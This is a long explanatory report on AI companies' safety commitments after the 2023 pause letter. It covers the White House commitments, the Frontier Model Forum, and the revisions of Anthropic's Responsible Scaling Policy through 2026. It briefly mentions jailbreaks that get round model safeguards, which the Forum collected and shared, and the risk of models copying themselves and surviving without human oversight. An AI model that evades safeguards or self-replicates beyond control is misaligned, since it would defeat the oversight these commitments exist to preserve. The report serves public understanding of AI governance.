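# AI Companies' Safety Commitments After the Calls for a Pause

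## The 2023 call for a pause and the kinds of promise that followed

AI safety commitments are public promises by the companies building the most capable AI systems about how they will test, secure and release those systems and, in some cases, stop work on them. Most began as voluntary commitments, which no law required and no regulator enforced. They concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Only a handful of companies, known in the field as labs, train such models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its subsidiary DeepMind) and Meta.

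AI companies made more safety promises after March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause. A pause here means a halt in training AI systems above some level of capability, for a set time or until some condition holds. No leading lab paused, but within four months several had made joint safety promises to the White House, and companies kept making new ones through 2026.

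### What the institute asked for

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier and ChatGPT less than four months earlier. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It did not call for a pause on AI development in general.

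The rest of the letter described how the pause should be used. Labs and independent experts would jointly write shared safety protocols, and outsiders would audit how the labs applied them. Any system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted developers to help policymakers establish new AI regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarking and other ways to tell real media from synthetic, audits and certification, legal liability for harm, public funding for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption.

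Kahn (2023) pointed out in one of the first news reports, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, that the letter did not define "more powerful" or include a method of verification. Within days, the institute partly addressed these gaps in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff wrote that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. They did not specify the threshold or explain who would check.

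More than 1,100 people had signed by the time of Kahn's report, and the institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak drew the most press attention. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the letter scientific credibility. Both had advised on the draft. A few research scientists at DeepMind also signed.

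Some signatories did not expect the letter to bring about a pause. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, sent 143 emails to early signatories, received 37 replies and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. They signed to alert the public, to speed up regulation, and to give developers a reason to slow down. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, spoke of "some cover" for cautious companies. The paper was coursework by two MIT students, and its sample was small and self-selected, but Max Tegmark, the letter's chief promoter, gave much the same account. Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the institute, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main aim was to make people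 feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Tegmark thought the letter had achieved this, and pointed to the Senate hearings that followed.

### The objections

Many critics thought nobody could enforce a pause. Andrew Ng, a deep-learning pioneer, wrote that there was no realistic way to carry one out without governments. He also opposed a government-imposed pause, arguing that governments halting technologies they do not understand would set a terrible precedent. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

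Tegmark told Albergotti that few companies make the necessary chips and that the largest data centres are visible from space, so governments could begin by making chip sellers identify their big buyers. In October 2023, in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, he asked the US Senate for registration of large training runs and for independent audits and licences before deployment. These proposals are a workable outline of a regulator, but they could not enforce a pause starting immediately, and the institute had conceded in its FAQs that the governance measures would take longer than six months.

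Others objected that a pause would reward whoever was behind. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, noted that a limit set at GPT-4 mainly restrained OpenAI, and that many signatories worked for organisations that could use the time to catch up. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made the same argument about countries, saying that a pause would "simply benefit China" and that industry should instead agree on its own guardrails (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That may well be right, but a longer pause, which would allow more safety work, would also weaken this reply.

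Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had a different worry about long pauses, which he explained to his biographer in *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026; passage reproduced in *williamkiely's shortform*). If a moratorium lasted ten years, chips and data centres would keep improving, so far more people could build dangerous systems when it ended, and "random actors" would have replaced the few leading labs that knew one another. The argument has force against a ten-year halt in training that leaves hardware alone, but much less against a six-month pause.

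Other critics thought the letter focused on the wrong dangers. DAIR (2023), a research institute, published a statement by researchers whose 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, *Stochastic Parrots*, was cited in the letter. They objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from existing harms: exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, predicted that the letter would add to the hype and help the companies it was supposed to restrain.

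One part of this objection can be tested by experiment. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits, with a control group that saw none. Catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In one of the three studies, readers rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower, but the effect fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests and disappeared in the larger study that followed. So the letter probably did not distract ordinary readers from present harms. Whether it shifted the attention of regulators and funders is unresolved, according to *Anthropomorphism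 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of this literature.

### How the labs answered

None of the leading labs agreed to pause, though they did not flatly dismiss the concern. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, liked the spirit of the letter. Asked on a podcast why he could not simply email his engineers to tell them to pause, he answered, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no effective way to pause without governments, and he backed regulation but not a moratorium, according to Mollman (2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*). An Anthropic spokesperson told Kahn that it was helpful for people to be debating approaches to safety, and pointed to an existing company blog post.

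Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took two weeks longer to respond. At an MIT event on 13 April, he agreed with parts of the letter's argument but said that it "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause", Business Insider reported. He added that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 between training and release. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, as The Decoder reported in *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. This was the closest any lab came to a pause in 2023, but Altman was only describing OpenAI's schedule. He made no promise and set no fixed period or conditions, and work building on GPT-4 continued.

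Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, declined to sign the letter. At the end of May all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not call for any work to stop. Fortune (2023) noted that many of its signatories had not signed the earlier letter.

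A year after the letter, the institute's executive director, Aguirre, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up, with vast new investment in training infrastructure.

### Why it is hard to stop alone

Tegmark argued that no company leader could drop out of the race alone. In an interview a month after the letter, which Struckman and Kupiec summarise, he blamed competition between companies and between countries for the pace of AI development. He called this pressure Moloch, after the monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. His institute had already written in its FAQs that it believed the labs themselves would like a pause. The institute was not speaking for the labs, but its belief fits what Pichai said in public.

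Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied the idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The table below illustrates the problem with invented scores for two labs, each of which can slow down or race. The first number in each cell is Lab A's score, the second is Lab B's, and higher is better.

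| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B slows, Lab A scores 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A scores 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. A scores higher by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both labs race and score 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both slowed.

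Suppose Lab A promises, "I will slow." If B believes it, B can score 3 by slowing or 4 by racing, so it races and leaves A with 1, the worst score in the table. Suppose A instead promises, "I will slow if you do." B now knows that A will match its choice, so B scores 3 if it slows and 2 if it races. Slowing is now better for B, and A can no longer end up with 1.

A promise to slow down only if a rival does is also much easier to make, because the lab can carry on as before for as long as the rival races. Two labs can both make this promise sincerely and keep racing while each waits for the other to slow down first. The promise can change their behavior only if each lab can see whether the other has slowed and holds back even when it could gain by racing ahead. The Future of Life Institute tried to meet these requirements by calling for a verifiable pause covering every key actor at once,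 with a government moratorium as a fallback.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely. Four of them change numbers in the table. A larger shared gain from cooperating raises the 3s, and a worse outcome when everyone races lowers the 2s. A smaller loss for a lab that slows alone raises the 1, and a smaller advantage for a lab that races alone lowers the 4. The fifth is trust, which affects what each lab expects the other to do. Askell and colleagues caution that the analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, and that late entrants do well in many industries.

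Much of the 2023 argument was about these numbers. Schmidt thought China would get the 4. The institute argued that nobody wins by launching a system that nobody can control, so racing alone would not really earn a 4. If the institute is right and the labs believe it, racing alone scores less than 3, and a lab that trusts its rival to slow down has no reason to race.

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that the situation is as stuck as the table implies. The people who say they are trapped include Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who are few, rich, well connected and able to call one another. Grace asks whether a pause would really fail to happen if they decided on one together. Players in the textbook version of the game cannot negotiate a binding deal, but these people could at least try. Grace's short post does not propose a way to verify compliance, though, and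 Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the 2023 letter, had already identified the obstacle when he told Struckman and Kupiec that the companies do not trust one another to follow suit. The same reasoning persisted in July 2026, when Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that lab employees calling for a slowdown accepted that no lab could do it alone.

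### The kinds of promise

No lab promised outright to stop. Over the following years, the labs made five other kinds of promise, illustrated below with invented wording.

| Kind of promise | Example | What an outsider needs in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| To disclose | "We will publish safety test results for each new model." | The publication itself |
| To follow a process | "Independent experts will test each model before release." | Word from the testers, and some idea of how much access they had |
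| To spend resources | "We will give a fixed share of our computing power to safety research." | The company's internal accounts |
| To stop under a condition | "If a model can do X, we will halt training until safeguard Y works." | The company's test results, and its judgement of what they mean |
| To act if rivals do | "We will slow down if the other leading labs do." | All of the above, for several companies |

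Promises to disclose, to follow a process or to spend resources take money and sometimes weeks to keep, and they may make the race safer, but they do not commit a lab to slowing down. A promise to stop under a condition is different in principle. It is an if-then commitment, which takes effect only when a stated condition is met, and its pause clause sets out when training or release must stop. A company gives up little when it makes such a promise, because the condition lies in the future and the company itself usually decides whether it has been met. Aguirre had a different objection, that the approach means experimenting until the experiments are manifestly dangerous and only then considering a pause. Its defenders can answer that a halt tied to evidence of danger is easier to justify to staff and investors than one tied to a date.

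Promises to act if rivals do carry the weakness already described. A company can keep such a promise for years without doing anything.

### Testing for influence and durability

Whether pressure for a pause produced a given promise is hard to establish, and four kinds of evidence bear on it.

The letter came so soon after ChatGPT that nearly everything later in 2023 followed both, so timing can seldom prove that the letter influenced a later development. It can rule out influence on earlier events, such as the European Commission's 2021 proposal of the European Union's AI Act, which Aguirre's anniversary list includes as regulatory progress since the letter.

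The reasons that companies and officials gave are better evidence, but they may partly be public relations, so a reason counts for more when it was awkward for the speaker to give. Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported a complaint by Alex Bores, a New York legislator, that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

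A company promise that matches a request from pause advocates is weak evidence of their influence unless the request was distinctively theirs. Watermarking was not distinctive, since *Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors rejected the letter, had proposed it in 2021. The request for outside review before training was not distinctive either. The institute took it from OpenAI, quoting a company statement that independent review and limits on the growth of computing power might become important "at some point". The letter was distinctive in demanding that labs halt training, as opposed to release, and that they all do so together. A later promise that contains either of those demands is much stronger evidence of influence than a promise to label synthetic images.

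The launch of ChatGPT is the most important rival explanation for the companies' promises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT brought interest and investment, which sped up development, and that the faster development raised concern. On that account, ChatGPT could have led to both the letter and the promises. The labs' earlier habits are another possible explanation. OpenAI had held back GPT-4 for testing before the letter appeared, and in 2019 Askell and colleagues had counted willingness to delay a release as part of responsible development.

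The extinction statement came out in May 2023, two months after the letter, so the letter could have prompted it. Hassabis, however, told Mallaby that he signed to answer people such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who in his view were dismissing the danger altogether. The statement shares the letter's alarm but makes none of its requests, and ChatGPT's success would explain the alarm equally well. The letter may have made it easier for executives to speak openly, but nothing suggests that it moved them towards pausing.

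A promise is durable if it is still in force with the same content and the company follows it even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. A promise is kept if the company did what it promised, although a conditional promise whose condition never arose is better described as untested. It is unmet if it still stands but the company has not done what it requires. It is rewritten if the company changed its content, whether to tighten or loosen it, and dropped if the company withdrew it or let it lapse without a replacement. Some promises became law when a legislature turned them into duties with penalties attached. Several of these labels can apply to one document, because a company may keep publishing its test results after deleting the clause about what it would do if the results were bad.

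## The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, four months after the letter, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first joint promises, agreeing on eight voluntary commitments with President Joe Biden's administration. They promised, among other things, to test new models before release, guard them against theft and label AI-generated images and sound, but they did not promise to pause or slow down.

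### From the letter to the commitments

In May 2023, about six weeks after the letter, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The aim was to stress the companies' responsibility to innovate with safeguards, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House then hosted a second meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request.

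When the letter came up at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May, Altman said that audits, safety standards and red-teaming mattered more than a six-month pause. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, for example by trying to get weapon-making instructions out of it. Altman also proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models, which went well beyond anything the companies promised in July.

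The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement on 30 May. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had not signed the pause letter, headed the list of signatories. Unlike the statement, which contained no specific requests, the July commitments listed specific tasks for the companies. They did not mention extinction.

Over the summer Biden met AI researchers in San Francisco, Harris met consumer, labour and civil-rights leaders, and officials consulted 20 other governments. Eight more companies made the commitments in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024.

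### What the companies promised

The table lists each commitment beside the closest request in the Future of Life Institute's letter. The third commitment concerns model weights. These are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone who copies them has the model.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Closest request in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Test major new models, with help from independent experts, for risks such as weapons, hacking, self-copying and bias | Independent experts to audit safety protocols |
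| 2. Information sharing | Join a forum that develops shared standards, and work towards sharing information on dangers | Safety protocols written jointly by labs and outside experts |
| 3. Security of model weights | Limit staff access to unreleased weights and watch for insider threats | Ways to track leaked models |
| 4. Reports from outsiders | Offer rewards for finding flaws | None |
| 5. Content labelling | Mark realistic AI-generated audio and images, and build tools to recognise them | Watermarking and other ways to tell real from synthetic |
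| 6. Public reporting | Publish each major new model's abilities, limits and safety test results | More transparent systems |
| 7. Research on social harms | Study bias and privacy, protect children, and empower trust and safety teams | Research to make systems safer |
| 8. Public benefit | Support frontier AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and educate students and workers | None |

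These are all promises to disclose information, follow a process or spend resources. None is an if-then commitment, so none requires a company to stop anything because of a test result.

At first, under the White House's July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the promises about particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and any other model yet released. The institute had called for a pause at nearly the same threshold, but the White House let labs keep training beyond it and asked for tests before release.

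The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company far behind OpenAI therefore had to test its next more powerful model, even if it was much weaker than GPT-4. The text was looser in other respects. Companies had to consider the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and could limit information sharing to comply with their contracts.

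The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called them only a first step towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the same view in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press pointed out in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (Fortune, 2023) that the companies had not specified who would audit them or hold them to account.

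### How the letter's requests fared

Of the proposals in the calls for a pause, the companies adopted watermarking most fully. They agreed to develop it for audio and images, along with tools that let people check whether a piece of content came from a given system. The commitment did not cover text or content that people would easily recognise as artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant.

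The commitments met the letter's request for outside scrutiny only in a much weaker form. The companies promised to use independent experts in their red-teaming, but they would run it themselves instead of submitting to an outside audit. The White House wrote in its introduction that companies have a duty to make sure products are safe before release, but the commitments set no level of safety that a model had to reach, let alone the letter's "beyond a reasonable doubt". A company could find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway without breaking its promise to test.

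In place of the shared protocols, the companies promised to join a forum for shared standards and best practices. The institute had wanted to redirect research towards safer systems, and the companies promised to advance safety research, including research into how AI systems reach their decisions. However, they did not promise to cut back on other work, and under the eighth commitment they agreed to support further development of frontier systems.

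The commitments include neither a pause nor the fallback of a government moratorium. They also omit certification, legal liability and the tracking of large pools of computing power. Companies cannot create a regulator or change liability law, so we can infer little from those omissions about what they were willing to do. However, they could have agreed to pause and to report their large training runs.

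Some of the promises address the concerns of the letter's critics better than those raised in the letter itself. For example, the seventh commitment's attention to bias, discrimination and privacy is close to what the DAIR researchers wanted.

### How much the letter explains

The White House did not mention the letter in either text of the commitments or in its September account of how they came about. This is weak evidence against the letter's influence, because an administration might have political reasons not to credit a campaign for a pause. The content of the commitments is stronger evidence. They include neither of the letter's distinctive demands, that training halt and that everyone halt at once, and watermarking and testing before release were both proposed before the letter.

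The administration had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, released a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, as the privacy group EPIC noted in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The framework is the only existing standard that the commitments name. By September officials were describing the commitments as a bridge to an executive order they were already drafting.

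The origin of the security promises is harder to trace. In April, *Policymaking In The Pause*, a Future of Life Institute policy paper that accompanied the letter, had recommended measures to prevent and track model leaks. But companies have a commercial interest in protecting their models from theft, and they had themselves asked the White House for a meeting on cybersecurity.

ChatGPT's success would explain why the commitments came in 2023, since it made AI an urgent political subject and gave the White House a short list of companies to approach. The pause letter may have added to the urgency that spring and made testing and labelling look like a middle course. The companies would probably have promised much the same things without it.

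### The Frontier Model Forum

Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the four companies from the May meeting, founded the Frontier Model Forum. It gave them an easy way to keep their promise to join a forum on shared standards. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum still had only those six members in June 2026, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), the congressional testimony of its executive director, Meserole. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese labs are not members.

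The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded non-profit with a policy against lobbying. Its tasks are to identify best practices, advance safety research and help companies share information. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. These sums are very small compared with what its members spend on AI.

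Much of the Frontier Model Forum's output is guidance. By the end of July 2026 it had issued 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports, according to its *Publications*. They cover topics such as how to test models for dangerous biological knowledge and when the results should trigger stronger safeguards. None of the titles concerns pausing or slowing development. Late in 2026 the Forum added a scale for rating the danger of cyber "jailbreaks". A jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards.

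The Forum's founders also put money into the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund whose other donors include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One result is the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Developers and regulators can use it to check for one of the dangers listed in the first commitment.

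The members of the Frontier Model Forum took longer to agree on information sharing, signing an agreement in March 2025, 20 months after founding the Forum. It covers flaws in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. By February 2026, the members had shared collections of jailbreaks and other security information under the agreement, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, and the Forum planned a trial with companies outside its membership. The Forum did not disclose how much its members had shared or how quickly.

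A lab will slow down for its rivals only if it can see what they are doing, and the agreement shows members only part of this. For example, one member can warn the others that a model has become dangerously good at hacking. But the three categories do not include what a company is training or when it plans to finish. The Forum is also not tasked with auditing its members, so it falls well short of the independently audited protocols in the letter.

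### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest attempt to find out whether the companies kept their commitments, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording of the eight commitments and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

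The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum admits only companies that can document a record of safety work, and its members are mostly large firms that publish a great deal, so the gap does not show that membership helped.

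Security of model weights was the weakest area. Wang and colleagues give its average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another, but the commitment ranks last on either figure. The averages differ only because Palantir, a data-analysis company, scores zero in their text and 100% in their table.

Companies also scored poorly on red-teaming, the most important promise for public safety, averaging 35%. Eight of the 16 showed that outsiders had tested their models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered all the listed risks, and only they earned the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST, access to their models.

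The companies scored highest on watermarking, averaging 92%, but that average is inflated. Half of them received full marks because they did not make models that produce audio or images, so the promise did not apply to them. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the score for any other commitment.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. The companies had promised to publish information mainly under the sixth commitment, so a firm could be guarding its weights carefully and still score zero because it had published nothing about it. Disclosing security measures in full might even help thieves. Some indicators are also so vague that almost any effort could count. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some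 abuse.

A high score shows that a company did something that matches its promise, but the company might have done the same without making one. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report within six months on what they did for each commitment and what they changed because of it. The White House did not require this, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether many of the promises were kept. The clearest gaps are in disclosure, where only five of the 16 companies earned the point for reporting safety evaluations.

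### After the change of administration

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but that did not cancel the commitments, which the companies had made separately. Their terms keep them in effect until regulations replace them. The White House pages that announced the commitments are now available only in an archive, and no official body checks whether the companies comply.

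Several companies had published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments. Wang and colleagues singled out Anthropic's page as a model because it matched each promise to the company's actions. In early March 2025 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from that page. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, the company appeared to have given no notice, and it left up its later promises to the Biden White House on sexual-abuse images. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, as People of Color in Tech reported in *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

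Anthropic still reports on many of the same subjects. Its July 2026 update covers outside testing, security, rewards for finding flaws, public reporting and research on bias. Anthropic labels each part of the page with the promises the work helps to fulfil. The labels refer to later agreements, including a code of conduct from the G7 group of wealthy democracies and the safety commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, but not to the 2023 White House commitments.

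## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its removal in 2026

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, it would pause until the safeguards were adequate. None of the White House commitments, made two months earlier, had obliged a company to stop if its tests went badly. The RSP was the first safety framework, a company's published policy on testing models for severe risks and responding to the results. Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026, having never paused under it.

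### How the first policy worked

Anthropic modelled the policy on biosafety rules, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-1 was for systems that posed no serious danger, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the chatbots of 2023, which might repeat dangerous information but added little to what a search engine could find. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a basic ability to act on its own. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped to fill in the details once it knew more about what such models could do.

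The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) preserves some details of the early rules, which worked as a repeating cycle:

1. Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities each time their effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.
2. It compared the results with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that triggers stricter safeguards. It aimed to get its warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute short of the threshold. Because it tested at every fourfold increase, a model should not have been able to jump past the threshold between two rounds of tests.
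3. If a model set off the warning, Anthropic had to prepare the next level's safeguards, some against theft of the model's weights and others against misuse by its users.
4. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic had to pause the training of more powerful models, or hold back their release, until they were.

The promise had one narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. Williams and Freund describe this exception in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of GovAI, a research centre for AI governance.

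### From a test result to stronger safeguards

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon of mass destruction. The main worry was biological weapons.

By then Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Passing them did not prove that a novice could build a weapon with a model's help, because the work also takes practical skill in a laboratory. But rules Anthropic had adopted in 2024 required it to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. It could no longer show this, so it acted as if the model had crossed the threshold.

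The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with such weapons. Anthropic also restricted who could get exemptions from the screening, paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and tightened security around the weights. The policy would have required Anthropic to hold the model back if these measures had not been ready, but they were, and it released the model without pausing.

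Anthropic credits the policy with making it develop the classifiers. The evidence about the danger stayed unclear. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out how much its models helped, but in February 2026 it still called the results ambiguous and noted that more powerful models come out before such studies finish.

### The argument over pausing in 2023

Anthropic published the policy six months after the pause letter. People who feared an AI catastrophe disagreed about whether it was a realistic way to get a pause or a way to avoid one.

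Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended the promise in an October 2023 post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. Hubinger argued that a call to pause immediately doesn't specify what has to happen before work can resume. A company with a responsible scaling policy states in advance what would make it stop and what would let it start again. Hubinger also thought that companies would agree more readily to a future pause, and that governments could then turn the companies' promises into law.

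Holden Karnofsky was more reluctant. He had worked on the idea of responsible scaling policies with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *We're Not Ready*, he wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause at once. But he saw the policies as a good compromise, because people who disagreed about how close the danger was could still agree on what a company should do if a model showed particular warning signs. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company in January 2025 and led the rewrite that removed the pause clause.

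Paul Christiano, who ran the research centre where METR began, thought that good policies could greatly reduce the risk but could not replace regulation. In a post on responsible scaling and regulation, he wrote that a lasting, properly enforced global pause that also covered AI hardware would reduce the risk further. He expected such a pause to be costly and politically difficult, and did not want it to be the only option.

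Simeon Campos, the head of SaferAI, a French non-profit, rejected the approach in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. Other dangerous industries first decide how much risk is tolerable, then estimate whether they are within that limit. Campos complained that Anthropic had done neither, and that its terms were vague enough to interpret as it liked. He also objected to the name, which implied that scaling up was responsible and might reassure governments that the risk was under control. Other critics argued that a company is not really bound by a policy it can rewrite whenever it likes.

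The letter's influence is easier to see here than in the White House commitments. The policy partly met one of the letter's two distinctive demands, because Anthropic would halt training, though only under some conditions and without the other labs. Karnofsky later wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of the policies. He said that he and METR wanted to make companies work harder on safeguards, try out rules that governments could adopt, and build agreement about the risks. He was defending the removal of the pause clause, so his account deserves some caution, but it fits what he wrote in 2023, when he hoped that the policies would build a consensus for conditional pausing and lead to regulation. The pause debate probably had more effect on how people argued for the policy than on whether it was created.

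### Looser rules in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic issued version 2.0 on 15 October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits four lapses from that year. It finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the text. Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and in one area Anthropic had not designed the tests to give the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

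Version 2.0 relaxed several of the rules that Anthropic had failed to meet. It raised the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic's reasons are believable, since a rushed test every three months may be worse than a careful one every six, and nobody could measure the margin reliably. Still, the 2023 critics had warned that companies would rewrite promises they found hard to keep, and Anthropic did so here.

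Other changes strengthened the policy in some ways and weakened it in others. Version 1.0 had specified tests in advance, whereas version 2.0 required Anthropic to argue that a model was well short of each threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company and led to the ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, but it also left outsiders without a fixed test to check. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also downgraded an older threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, so that reaching it would prompt more testing but not automatically require stronger safeguards.

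Version 2.0 kept the promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but it broadened the exception. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then make the case to the US government for regulation. The exception had previously covered emergencies in which a reckless actor was on the verge of causing a catastrophe, but under version 2.0 an ordinary competitor could trigger it.

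Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. It no longer required the company to protect its model weights against sophisticated insiders, including employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That argument is reasonable for amateur bioweapons, but Anthropic still lowered part of the standard just before it had to meet it.

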